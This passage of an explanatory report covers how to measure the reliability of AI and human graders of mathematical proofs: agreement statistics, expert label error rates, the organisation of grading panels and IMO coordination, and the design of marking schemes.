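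where T₁ counts the pairs that only the experts score equally and T₂ the pairs that only the judge scores equally. The result runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones.

Rank correlation does not detect a constant shift in scores. If the experts' scores run from 0 to 5 and a judge adds two points to each, the correlation is perfect even though every score is wrong. A judge can also raise its correlation across problems by recognizing which problems are hard, since proofs of hard problems tend to be worse. Ma and colleagues avoid the second problem by computing tau-b separately for each problem and averaging the results, which tests whether the judge can tell a better proof of a problem from a worse one.

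Averaging scores before correlating them hides much more disagreement. Luong and colleagues compared their automatic grader's average score for each of 14 models with the average human score. The Pearson correlations were 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. When models had to sort individual solutions into four quality levels, the best of them, o3, was right only 54% of the time. Part of the difference is that the automatic grader had reference solutions and grading guidelines, which the models sorting individual solutions lacked. The rest comes from averaging over 30 problems, which cancels many errors on single proofs. A judge whose average scores correlate at 0.96 with human averages can therefore probably rank models, but it may still misgrade an individual student's proof.

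### How often are the experts wrong?

Every measure so far treats the expert verdict as correct. Researchers can estimate how often it is wrong by having two people grade the same proof. About a tenth of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus had two graders, whose verdicts matched 90.4% of the time.

Suppose that each grader is wrong with probability p, independently of the other. Both are right with probability (1 − p)². Both are wrong with probability p², and they then agree too, because there are only two possible verdicts. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore solve

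0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives p = (1 − √(2 × 0.904 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 5%. The agreement figure has a margin of 2.6 percentage points either way, so p could be anywhere from about 3.6% to 6.5% even if the assumptions hold.

Most disagreements in the corpus arose because somebody had overlooked an error, which suggests that one assumption is wrong, namely that graders are equally likely to err on good and bad proofs. If every disagreement arose from an overlooked error, graders would never fail a good proof, and their false pass rate would be about 8% or 9%.

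Independence is the more doubtful assumption. A flaw subtle enough to get past one experienced grader may well get past another, and the two then agree on the wrong verdict. Double grading can therefore reveal careless slips, but not mistakes that both graders make. Suppose 6 out of every 100 proofs contain a flaw that both graders always miss. To reach 90.4% agreement, the graders must agree on 84.4 of the other 94, and the same equation gives an error rate of 5.4% on those 94. Their total error rate is then 6% + 0.94 × 5.4%, or about 11%, but the formula would still give 5% because the observed agreement is still 90.4%.

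### A ceiling on every judge's score

Errors in the expert labels limit how good a judge can look. If a judge is right on a share a of the proofs and the labels are wrong on a share p, independently of the judge, then

measured agreement = a × (1 − p) + (1 − a) × p

If p is 5%, a perfect judge scores 95% and a judge that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%, so label errors also reduce the measured difference between the two judges from 5 points to 4.5. A score above 95% would mean either that the labels are more accurate than estimated or that the judge makes the same mistakes as the graders, perhaps because it learned from their labels.

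*BLUEX v2* treats the agreement between two human reviewers, a kappa of 0.82, as the practical upper limit for its AI judge. This is a sensible target, but a judge can agree with an expert more often than another expert does. Two graders who each err 5% of the time agree about 90% of the time, while a perfect judge would agree with either of them 95% of the time.

Label errors distort a judge's measured false fail rate most when good proofs are rare. If experts with a 5% error rate labelled the 1,000 proofs, of which 30 are good, they would pass 28 or 29 of the good proofs and 48 or 49 of the bad ones. More than 60% of the proofs labelled "good" would then be bad. A perfect judge would reject those bad proofs, so its false fail rate would appear to be above 60%.

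One remedy is to re-examine the disagreements. If a judge and the labels each have independent error rates of 5%, the label is wrong in half of their disagreements. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, and its grades matched the humans' on 22 and the judges' on 18. Another model's grade does not establish which earlier grade was right, so experts still have to reread the disputed proofs. Nie and colleagues had one human expert do this for Hard2Verify. Rereading only the disagreements will still miss errors that the judge and the experts share.

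Even imperfect labels are much better than none, because reliability statistics computed only from a judge's own verdicts can miss its errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested one such statistic, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate strong responses from weak ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers constructed so that the correct verdict on every item was certain. KR-20 was almost the same for the judge's verdicts (0.5223) as for the correct ones (0.5231). In simulations that held the judge's error rate fixed, changing the mix of answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, so it mostly reflected the answers rather than the judge's accuracy. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones showed that the judge was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and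 rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

### Many proofs from few problems

A benchmark can contain hundreds of proofs but only a few problems. The sample of 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench covers 30 problems, and Ospanov and colleagues had experts grade 48 solutions to six problems. Proofs of the same problem are not independent tests of a judge. If the judge fails to detect that a lemma is false, it will probably accept every proof that uses it.

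The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that results are independent. For the judge that agrees with experts on 83 of 100 proofs, it gives a 95% interval of about 7 percentage points either way. If the 100 proofs are ten attempts at each of ten problems, and the judge is either right about all ten attempts at a problem or wrong about all of them, the sample is effectively only ten observations and the margin grows to about 23 points. Most cases fall between these two. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that adjusts for the correlation between results within a group. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was three times the ordinary one.

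Resampling whole problems is a simple way to get a suitable interval. For a benchmark with 30 problems, a program draws 30 problems at random, allowing repeats, and includes every proof of each problem it draws. It calculates the statistic on that collection and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% interval. The method works for percent agreement, kappa, and the error rates. With only six problems, even this interval is rough.

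The choice of what to resample can change a conclusion. Grayzel tested whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash was equivalent to the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.7. The test required the interval for the difference in agreement to lie within 5 percentage points of zero. DeepSeek passed when individual proofs were resampled, but when whole problems were resampled, the interval widened beyond 5 points in DeepSeek's favour. The data still supported the claim that DeepSeek was no more than 5 points worse, but no longer showed that the two were equivalent.

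## How far human graders agree, and how to organise them

Most of the statistics above treat expert grades as the standard. Experts who grade alone and without written rules can differ by several points on a student's proof of an elementary theorem. Panels with written rules and a coordinator report much closer agreement. However, the panels and the lone graders marked different proofs on different scales, so organisation may not fully explain the difference.

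### Mathematicians grading alone

For *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, Robert Moore interviewed four professors twice. In the first interview, they scored six proofs by undergraduates out of 10. In the second, they read each other's marks and comments on three of these proofs, graded the three again, and scored a seventh. On five of the seven proofs, the scores varied by at least 3 points.

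The range makes the professors look further apart than a typical pair of them probably was. Four graders form six pairs, and the range is the widest gap among them. If the scores were 9, 8, 8 and 6, the range would be 3, but the average gap between two graders would be 1.5. The widest gap still matters, because a student who received the 6 could reasonably object to it.

The professors agreed that the most important qualities of a good proof were logical correctness, clarity, fluency and a demonstration of understanding. The hard part was deciding how serious an error was and inferring, partly by guesswork, what thinking had led the student to make it.

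Miller, Infante and Weber (2018), in *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs*, studied the guess more directly. In interviews that Davies and colleagues later reanalysed, nine mathematicians judged shortened proofs of three theorems, first as a colleague's work and then as a student's. One theorem states that some run of 100 consecutive whole numbers contains no prime. The shortened proofs left out details such as the definition of a new variable. When judging the proofs as a student's, the mathematicians also saw a complete version of each and scored both versions out of 10.

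The nine graders often gave a proof full marks when it was presented as an instructor's work and a different score when it was presented as a student's. All nine could follow the shortened proofs, so confusion was not why they took off points. One did not mind a student going straight from "n² is even" to "n is even", because she thought nobody would write that without understanding it. Another said she would take off points for a gap if the course required students to explain even the easiest steps.

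The author's identity also affected how carefully some of them read. One mathematician said she had read the supposed colleague's proof assuming it was correct. A grader who assumes this may miss an error that she would penalise if she noticed it.

Larger studies have measured only whether graders judge an argument valid. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether one argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after seeing a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, which suggests that many of them had a different standard rather than having simply overlooked the problem.

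A study of a single argument cannot show how common such disagreements are. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical ones were valid. They disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but the mathematicians regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

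These results are compatible because mathematicians can agree about ordinary valid proofs and still disagree about flawed or incomplete ones, which graders see often. Graders also have to decide how many points to deduct. Two professors who agree that a proof has a gap may still score it differently, with one taking off 1 point and the other 4.

### Two organised panels

The Open Proof Corpus and ProofBench both used panels of experienced problem solvers with agreed instructions.

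| | Open Proof Corpus | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 5,062 | 435 |
| Graders | 13 | 5 |
| Their background | IMO contestants, or finalists in national selection for the IMO | Putnam-level or national olympiad experience |
| Scale | Correct or incorrect | 0 to 7 |
| Graded more than once | About 10% | 41% |
| Agreement | 90.4% gave the same verdict | 87.5% were within one point |

In the Open Proof Corpus, about 500 proofs had two graders, who disagreed on just under 50 of them. About 43% of the whole corpus is correct. If the same share of the double-graded proofs is correct, two graders would agree on 51% by chance, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.80. In ProofBench, about 178 solutions had more than one grader, and about 22 of those received scores two or more points apart.

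Most of the disagreements that Dekoninck and colleagues reviewed arose because a grader overlooked an error, whereas Inglis and colleagues found that graders had different standards. A written rule can settle a difference in standards, but no rule will help when a grader has missed something, so a second reader is needed.

Speed may have contributed to these slips. The 13 graders finished in four weeks, each averaging about 15 gradings a day, weekends included. The researchers accepted from the start that graders could not spend hours on each problem.

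### Why 90.4% and 87.5% are not comparable

It would be easy to conclude that the Open Proof Corpus graders were slightly more consistent. The two percentages count different things, however. Graders of the corpus had to mark a solution correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. Applying this cutoff to pairs of scores shows how the two measures can disagree:

| Two graders' scores | Within one point? | Same verdict with a cutoff of 5? |
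|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Yes | No |
| 5 and 7 | No | Yes |
| 0 and 3 | No | Yes |
| 1 and 7 | No | No |

A panel whose graders often split between 4 and 5 will have high within-one agreement but low agreement on verdicts. The pattern will be reversed if the graders agree on which proofs are hopeless but not on how much partial credit to give.

The agreement expected by chance also differs between sets of proofs. If two graders spread their scores evenly and at random over the eight values from 0 to 7, they will be within one point of each other 34% of the time. If each randomly gives 70% of the proofs a 0 and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven values, the figure rises to 58%. A set with many proofs that deserve a 0 therefore makes any panel look more consistent.

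Researchers can avoid most of this trouble by publishing every grader's original score, because readers can then apply whichever measure and cutoff they need.

### Setting up a panel

The first step is to choose graders who know the field. Dekoninck and colleagues contacted each grader personally and gave undergraduate problems only to those with the right background. Field also matters because equally competent graders can apply different standards, as the split between pure and applied mathematicians in the study by Inglis and colleagues suggests. It makes sense to recruit graders from the audience the proof is meant to convince.

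The next step is a pilot. In the Open Proof Corpus, four experienced graders marked about 300 proofs before the main work began, and about 35% of these proofs had two graders, giving roughly 105 pairs of verdicts. If 90% of the pairs agreed, there would be only about ten disagreements, and the agreement rate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. A pilot of this size can't measure agreement precisely, but reading the disagreements closely may reveal gaps in the instructions.

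The graders then have to agree on a common standard, a step known as *calibration*. The five ProofBench experts aligned their judgements and agreed on rules for edge cases before the main grading. The Open Proof Corpus developed its instructions with its graders and revised them after the pilot. Under these instructions, a solution loses only a point for a calculation error that is easy to fix, a missing edge case that is easy to prove, or a skipped step that takes little reasoning. It fails if it calls a step trivial when the reason isn't immediately obvious, omits long algebra, or generalises from a pattern without proving it. It may cite any theorem that is easy to find online, such as one with a Wikipedia article.

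Rules this specific can settle arguments that would otherwise keep recurring. Weber's eight mathematicians split over a theorem about primes. That theorem has a Wikipedia article, so the corpus rules allow a solution to use it. A teacher might well choose the opposite rule, but agreement depends on all the graders following the same one.

The instructions should also specify the level and purpose of the proof. Davies and colleagues describe one mathematician who grew stricter as the semester went on, so the same proof could get a lower mark at the end of her course than at the start. Another would accept a shortened proof from a real analysis student but was less convinced by it from a beginner. Weber and Czocher found that mathematicians were less tolerant of a gap when a proof had to establish a new result than when it appeared in an expository journal for recreation.

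Although graders need to know the intended level, they don't need to know the author. The Open Proof Corpus removed the names of the models from the proofs, but this doesn't always hide the author. When Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck, it cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist in more than 15 solutions, often to problems that had nothing to do with geometry. No other model in the corpus did this. A grader who noticed this could have recognised the model, and preventing that would have required removing the citation too.

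Graders should be free to abstain, because otherwise a tired grader has to guess. Graders for the Open Proof Corpus could decline a proof if they lacked the expertise or found the argument too convoluted, and they could mark a verdict as uncertain. But if graders decline the most tangled proofs and nobody else takes them, the remaining set is easier to grade than the original, and a model that writes tangled proofs is scored without some of its worst work. The coordinator should pass these proofs to someone else and report how many nobody would grade.

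The uncertainty flag marks only some of the doubtful verdicts. Graders used it on less than 3% of the corpus, while pairs of graders disagreed on almost 10% of the proofs they shared. Most disagreements came from overlooked errors, and a grader who has not seen an error has no reason to feel unsure.

During the main work, a second person should grade a random sample without seeing the first grade. When agreement is near 90%, a sample of 100 proofs estimates the agreement rate with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and 500 proofs reduce it to about 2.6. Even 500 proofs are too few to rank the graders. With 13 graders and two grades per proof, each person grades about 77 of them and typically has seven or eight disagreements. A grader with 12 may be careless, but in a panel of 13 equally careful people, at least one would more likely than not reach 12 by chance. The coordinator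 therefore has to read the disputed proofs to see who was right. In the Open Proof Corpus, the coordinator did this and spoke to graders who had many discrepancies.

Finally, graders discuss their disagreements. They should record their original scores first, because agreement after discussion is weak evidence of how reliable a single grade is. Discussion works well for an overlooked error, since one grader can point to the line and the other can check it. It may fail when graders disagree about the standard itself, and someone then needs the authority to decide. The mathematicians who kept their verdict after hearing the objection to the calculus argument would probably have kept it in a meeting too.

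### AI notes for human graders

After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began to show their graders a summary of each proof and a list of possible gaps and missing steps, both written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They told the model not to give a verdict. The graders said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

The risk is that graders will start to miss the errors that the model misses. A grader with a list of three suspicious steps may check those and skim the rest. To test for this, the researchers used o4-mini as a judge and compared its verdicts with the graders' verdicts from before and after the summaries appeared. If the summaries had swayed graders towards the model's judgements, agreement should have risen. It did not change significantly, and the researchers concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias.

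This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The team added harder competitions when models did well on the easier ones, so the proofs graded with and without summaries may not have been comparable. Harder proofs could have lowered agreement while the summaries raised it. Agreement might also have risen for a good reason, because the model had pointed out real errors. A cleaner test would show summaries for a random half of the proofs and have experts recheck the disputed verdicts in both halves.

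The researchers left the summaries out of their experiments on choosing the best of several proofs, because o4-mini was choosing the proofs and the human grades had to be independent of it. The same precaution makes sense whenever human grades will be used to test an AI judge. Elsewhere, however, the study used labels from the corpus to score AI judges, including o4-mini, and any bias from the summaries would have favoured o4-mini.

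### How the IMO settles a score

The International Mathematical Olympiad has a long-established procedure for disputes called *coordination*, described in its *Regulations* (2025). Before the contest, the Jury, which consists of the national team leaders and a chair, approves a marking scheme for each problem. Afterwards, the contestant's team leader and deputy use that scheme to assess each solution. A group of coordinators from the host country's organisation, who specialise in that problem, independently assesses the same solution with the same scheme.

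Two coordinators then meet the team's representatives, normally the leader and deputy, to discuss the solutions and try to agree on a whole number of points from 0 to 7 for each. If they agree, they sign a form. If not, the matter goes to the Problem Captain, who is responsible for that problem, and then to the Chief Coordinator. If the leader still disagrees, the Chief Coordinator recommends a score to the Jury, which decides by a simple majority.

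This arrangement gives every solution at least two independent readings, whereas only one in ten solutions in the Open Proof Corpus received them. The 2026 olympiad had 666 contestants and six problems, which meant almost 4,000 solutions.

In coordination, leaders know whose work is being graded, and the regulations make them responsible for seeing that their team gets fair scores. The coordinators guard against bias because they are independent of the team and can compare solutions to the same problem from many countries. They would not be independent of the host country's team, so the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem take over for those contestants, with the Problem Captain's help.

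The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) has a similar system but sends disputes between a leader and the Chief Coordinator to a smaller group. EGMO's *Appeal committee* requires this group to follow the approved marking scheme. The group may change the scheme only in special situations, with permission from both the Jury's chair and the Chief Coordinator. This restriction protects contestants whose scores are already settled, since marking one contestant more generously would be unfair to the others.

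A benchmark team can copy much of this at modest cost by assigning graders to specific problems, having them score separately, and naming in advance who will break a deadlock. It should also keep the original scores. When only an agreed 5 is recorded, the two sides may have begun at 5 and 5 or at 2 and 7, so official olympiad results can't be used to estimate how reliable one reader is.

### Who graded the AI entries

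AI companies have not always used IMO graders for the scores they report on IMO problems. In 2025, Google and OpenAI each reported 35 points out of 42. Google was in the first group of AI developers whose results IMO coordinators graded and certified (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI did not enter. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI ran its model on the problems itself and announced its result before Google did. Three outside IMO medallists graded OpenAI's solutions, according to a Reuters report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold At International Math Olympiad*.

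In July 2026, the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) announced that its model dots-note-3.0 had achieved a perfect score at the maths Olympiad. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, calls it the first AI model to do so. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. Other perfect scores followed within days (InternetUA, *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*, 2026).

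| Year | System | Reported score | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three outside IMO medallists |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | The IMO's organisers, according to RedNote |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | None named in InternetUA's account |
| 2026 | Four models, including Kimi K3, run by the investor Deedy Das | 42 each | None named in InternetUA's account |

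RedNote said that it received the problems only after the contestants had taken the exam, that it had to submit its solutions by a deadline, and that the rules prohibited human help. Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, reported his results on LinkedIn.

A coordinator has compared many solutions to the same problem under the scheme that the Jury approved. Outside graders can be just as strict, and a medallist certainly knows what a complete solution looks like, but they may lack both the scheme and the comparison. This matters most for partial credit, and less for a solution that is plainly complete or plainly wrong. A perfect score can only be wrong by being too high, so a reader who doubts a 42 has to look for flaws that the graders missed in the six proofs.

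### Asking which of two proofs is better

Many disagreements about points come from differences in strictness. A strict professor might give 2 points out of 7 to argument (b), the flawed proof about divisibility by 8, while a lenient one might give it 5, but both would still say argument (a) is better. In *comparative judgement*, graders therefore see two proofs at a time and say only which is better, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a rating for each proof.

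A common choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If proofs A and B have ratings r_A and r_B, then

probability that a grader prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If two proofs have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. Suppose graders prefer proof A to proof B in 15 comparisons out of 20. The odds are 3 to 1, so the model puts A's rating ln 3 ≈ 1.1 above B's. If B beats a third proof, C, by the same margin, A's rating is about 2.2 above C's. The model then predicts that graders would prefer A to C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Graders therefore don't have to compare all 4,950 pairs in a set of 100 proofs.

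Mathematicians seem to agree well when they grade by comparison. Davies and colleagues report that a 2020 comparative judgement study by Davies, Alcock and Jones found high reliability in mathematicians' preferences among texts written by students. *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) found "an extremely high level of agreement" among 38 mathematicians who compared several proofs of the same proposition.

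Neither result shows that comparative judgement would find errors reliably. The second study assessed how well a proof explains its result, and a proof can explain the main idea well but still contain a gap. Agreement also depends on how much the proofs differ in quality. Graders will easily agree on the order of an excellent proof, a mediocre one and a blank page, but may do no better than chance on ten proofs of almost equal quality. And if most graders miss the flaw in a well-written proof, they will agree that it belongs near the top.

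Another limitation is that the formula uses only differences between ratings. Adding 5 to every rating changes none of the predictions, so the ratings alone don't establish a pass mark. If all 20 proofs in a set are invalid, the best one still ranks first, and its rating doesn't show that it is invalid. One solution is to include a few proofs whose scores an experienced panel has already settled. If a proof that barely deserves a pass has a rating of 0.4, the coordinator can set the cutoff there.

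Comparisons also take a lot of reading. If each of 100 proofs appears in ten comparisons, graders make 500 comparisons, which take 1,000 readings, including rereadings. Scoring every proof twice takes 200. The extra effort may be worthwhile for short student work, where the ranking matters and a marking scheme would be hard to write. For long proofs that must be accepted or rejected, a second careful reading is a better use of the time.

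## Writing a marking scheme that reduces disagreement

Graders need to agree on how many points each step of a proof is worth. A marking scheme sets these values in advance for a particular problem. Competitions rarely publish their schemes, so the experts who graded olympiad solutions for *MathArena* in 2025 first wrote their own, modelled on the official ones. In the ProofBench study, every problem has a scheme, but AI judges were also tested without one.

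### The parts of a scheme

Ma and colleagues print their scheme for Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO. In the problem, P is a polynomial of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. Contestants must prove that P has a nonreal root.

The reference solution assumes, for contradiction, that all the roots are real. It first reduces the problem to n = k + 1. Up to a constant multiple, P is then (x + r₁)(x + r₂)…(x + rₙ). Leaving out one factor at a time gives n polynomials of degree k, each of which must have a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients are never zero, which leaves n − 2 positions, so two of the n polynomials have a zero in the same position. Suppose these two omit x + r₁ and x + r₂, and let Q be P without either factor. Two neighbouring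 coefficients of Q, b and c, then satisfy r₁b + c = 0 and r₂b + c = 0. Subtracting gives (r₁ − r₂)b = 0. Since r₁ and r₂ differ, b is 0, and so is c. The proof ends with a lemma that a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients cannot have all its roots real and distinct.

The scheme's *checkpoints*, the steps that earn points, are the reduction (1 point), the shared zero (2 points), the two zeros in a row (2 points) and the lemma (2 points). They are additive, so a contestant's score is the sum of the points for the checkpoints reached. A complete proof for k = 1 can substitute for the reduction and earn its point, and a partial proof of the lemma earns 1 of its 2 points.

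A marking scheme that adds up checkpoints should state whether a later step can earn points when it relies on an earlier one that failed. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in correct USAMO solutions and scored the results. When a fundamental step had a gap, they deducted points for later steps as well. Without a stated rule, other graders might reasonably credit those later steps.

A *cap* is the highest score that a solution with a particular flaw can get. For Problem 2, the caps are 3 for stopping after the shared zero, 5 for a flawed lemma and 6 for an unjustified reduction. These match the checkpoint totals (1 + 2 = 3, 7 − 2 = 5 and 7 − 1 = 6), so they mainly stop a generous grader from adding a point for promising ideas. But two graders can easily disagree about whether an unfinished proof of the lemma is partial, which brings the total to 6, or flawed, which limits it to 5. The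 scheme could avoid this by deducting 1 point for a missing case and 2 for a false claim.

A *deduction* subtracts a fixed number of points. The scheme for Problem 2 deducts 1 point for minor gaps, such as never using r₁ ≠ r₂. Without that fact, (r₁ − r₂)b = 0 does not imply b = 0. The roots are distinct by the problem's hypothesis, so a reader can repair the gap immediately.

A grader can penalize the same mistake twice by withholding checkpoints and then applying a deduction. Ma and colleagues found that their AI judge, ProofGrader, did this when marking a solution to a 2022 Putnam problem. The solution handled several cases correctly but ended with a wrong expression, and the double penalty brought its score down to 0. Ma and colleagues' instructions for writing schemes allow only the single largest deduction. It would also help to state that no deduction applies to an error for which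 a checkpoint has already been withheld.

The last part of the scheme lists things that earn no points: assuming a special case without justification, naming theorems, working through examples, and noting that the roots are nonzero because P(0) ≠ 0. Without this list, a grader who wants to reward effort might give a point for any of them.

Under some schemes, graders score the solution as a whole instead of adding up points for steps. Ma and colleagues used one such scheme as a model, written by Evan Chen for the United States Emergent Mathematicians Olympiad (USEMO). The problem concerns numbers whose digits in every base from 4 to 10,000 include 2, 0, 2, 3 in a row. A solution that fails to overcome the main difficulty gets at most 2 points, however many smaller ideas it contains. A complete solution gets 7, minus 1 or 2 for a limited flaw. Scores of 3 and 4 are therefore rare, so graders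 argue less about half-finished work.

A language model can write the first draft of a marking scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the ProofBench schemes, and in the last round of tuning two experts rated 36 drafts from 0 to 3. Both gave 35 of them at least a 2. Their main complaint was that many drafts awarded points merely for stating a lemma, definition or formula. But Dekoninck and colleagues report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that they had to revise most of their drafts for the 2026 USAMO substantially by hand.

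### A scheme for the divisibility proof

Argument (b) is that n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) is divisible by 8 "since one factor is even and one is a multiple of 4". Without a scheme, two graders who overlook nothing might still score it differently. A strict grader might give it 2 points out of 7 because the inference is invalid, and a lenient one might give it 5 because one more sentence would complete it.

Here is a scheme that they could have agreed on beforehand:

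| What the solution does | Points |
|---|---|
| States that one factor is a multiple of 4 | 2 |
| Shows that two different factors are even | 4 |
| Takes a 4 from one of these factors and a 2 from the other | 1 |
| Only checks particular values of n | 0 |
| Omits the reason why one of the four factors is a multiple of 4 | No deduction |
| Gives a complete proof by another valid method | 7 |

Both graders now have to decide whether the text shows that two different factors are even. It doesn't, so argument (b) earns only the 2 points for the multiple of 4. The lenient grader may still think 2 is harsh, and could have argued for a different split of the points while the scheme was a draft.

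If the second line said only "finds an even factor", both graders could give argument (b) those 4 points and probably the last point too. They would then agree on 7 out of 7 for an invalid proof. Dekoninck and colleagues found that small issues of phrasing often misled the AI judges on the 2026 USAMO and were a major source of disagreement with the human grades. It therefore makes sense to try a scheme on a few real solutions first. For ProofBench, two experts separately scored 108 solutions to 36 problems and discussed their differences before the main grading began.

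A scheme for one problem can also help graders catch errors they might otherwise overlook, which general rules do little to prevent. The line about two different factors shows a tired grader where to look, unlike a rule such as "fail a proof that skips a nontrivial step". But it only works for mistakes that whoever wrote the scheme expected.

### How many levels should the scale have?

Using a scale with fewer points may not prevent disagreements about scores. The two graders of argument (b) are an example, and the table gives the scores they might choose on several scales.

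| Scale | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect, as in the Open Proof Corpus | Incorrect | Correct |
| 0, 1, 6 or 7, as AI judges use on IMO-GradingBench | 1 | 6 |
| QEDBench's six levels, with only their general descriptions | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 to 7, with no scheme | 2 | 5 |
| 0 to 7, with the scheme above | 2 | 2 |

On the four-level scale, a 3-point difference between graders becomes a 5-point difference. Coarse scales hide small disagreements but enlarge the ones that remain. These graders disagree about how serious a particular flaw is, so they need a rule about that flaw.

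A correct-or-incorrect verdict suits people who only want to know whether to accept a proof, and written rules on tolerable omissions, like those of the Open Proof Corpus, make the cutoff clearer. A points scale can give credit to a proof that is mostly correct. In their conference slides, Ma and colleagues describe a solution to a 2025 IMO problem that contained an incorrect inequality and a false side claim. Experts scored it 6 out of 7, but a binary judge discarded it.

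Luong and colleagues sorted the human scores in IMO-GradingBench into four categories (correct, almost, partial and incorrect) to reduce the noise in fine-grained scoring. The four scores 0, 1, 6 and 7 come from a grading prompt released with that benchmark. Like Chen's scheme, they omit the middle scores, but Chen's scheme also lists the ideas in the problem that put a solution above or below the gap. The benchmark also has a marking scheme for each problem, but Grayzel did not show it to the judges. Without it, a judge grading a half-finished proof has to choose between 1 and 6 using the general descriptions and the reference solution.

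Gonzalez and colleagues count 0.9 as a pass but not 0.75 on QEDBench's six-level scale, so the verdict can depend on whether a grader calls a gap a mistake or a thin explanation. Their experts adapted the levels to each problem, which should settle many of these cases.

A full 0–7 scale keeps the most information but takes the most work. In ProofBench, graders whose scores differed by more than a point had to agree on a band (0, 1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7) and then settle the exact score within it. RefGrader, which presents a system that writes rubrics automatically, uses a 1–4 scale for its own set of proofs because a 0–7 scale was expected to take longer and produce more inconsistencies.

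### Crediting an approach that nobody foresaw

Someone might prove the divisibility claim by grouping the factors differently. Let m = n(n+3) = n² + 3n. Then (n+1)(n+2) = n² + 3n + 2 = m + 2, so the product is m(m+2). One of n and n+3 is even, so m is even. Then m and m + 2 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is divisible by 8.

This proof deserves 7 points and gets them under the last line of the scheme. But suppose the student shows that m and m + 2 are both even and then stops. The factors in the scheme were n, n+1, n+2 and n+3, so a grader who read it literally would give no points. A sensible grader would notice that m and m + 2 serve the same purpose as the two different even factors and award the 4 points.

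Ma and colleagues wrote this policy into their judge's instructions. The judge matches each step of an unfamiliar proof to the checkpoint with the same logical role, and does not penalise a proof for omitting a step that its method does not need. If the scheme's author knows of several approaches, the scheme can list a separate chain of checkpoints for each. Graders then score every chain and keep only the highest total, so a contestant cannot add up points from several unfinished proofs.

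A marking scheme can also give points for results instead of steps. The experts who reviewed the ProofBench drafts pointed to a 2024 USEMO problem that involves proving a bound. The drafts gave points for steps of the official solution, whereas Chen's scheme gave more points for stronger bounds. A contestant who proves a weaker bound by an unexpected route gets credit under Chen's scheme, and graders don't have to match the proof to the official steps.

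AI judges need explicit instructions not to penalize a proof for taking a different approach from the instructor's. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), an AI judge sometimes compared a student's proof directly with the instructor's solution and lowered the grade because the approach was different.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, tried to reduce the number of unforeseen approaches by collecting many correct solutions from an online olympiad forum. Their system grades a proof in five steps, each a separate call to a language model:

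1. It sorts the reference solutions for the problem into groups with similar approaches.
2. It finds the group closest to the proof.
3. It breaks a reference solution from that group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides 7 points among the main ideas and writes rules for partial credit.
5. It looks for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference solution, and scores it with the new rubric.

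Mahdavi and colleagues designed this because a model that can solve a problem one way may be unable to judge how close a different approach came to working. Their baseline was a single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro with general descriptions of the eight scores and no reference solution. On 385 MathArena solutions, which they thinned out because so many had scored 0, its mean absolute error was 2.32 points. It was within one point of the human score 32% of the time, while always giving the most common score would have been within one point 56% of the time. Most of its errors were overly generous scores for proofs that deserved 4 or less.

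The five-step versions agreed better with the human grades than the baseline did. But they added reference solutions and more model calls as well as a rubric, so the comparison does not show how much the rubric contributed.

Writing a rubric for each approach could also be unfair if one approach got an easier rubric than another. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), which uses the same method to compare models, reduces this risk by writing the rubrics once per problem and giving every judge the same set. Sharing rubrics leaves less room for interpretation, but judges can still apply them differently. Gemini 2.5 scored the same proofs an average of 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 did, giving partial credit to work that the newer model scored at zero.

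### What a scheme does for an AI judge

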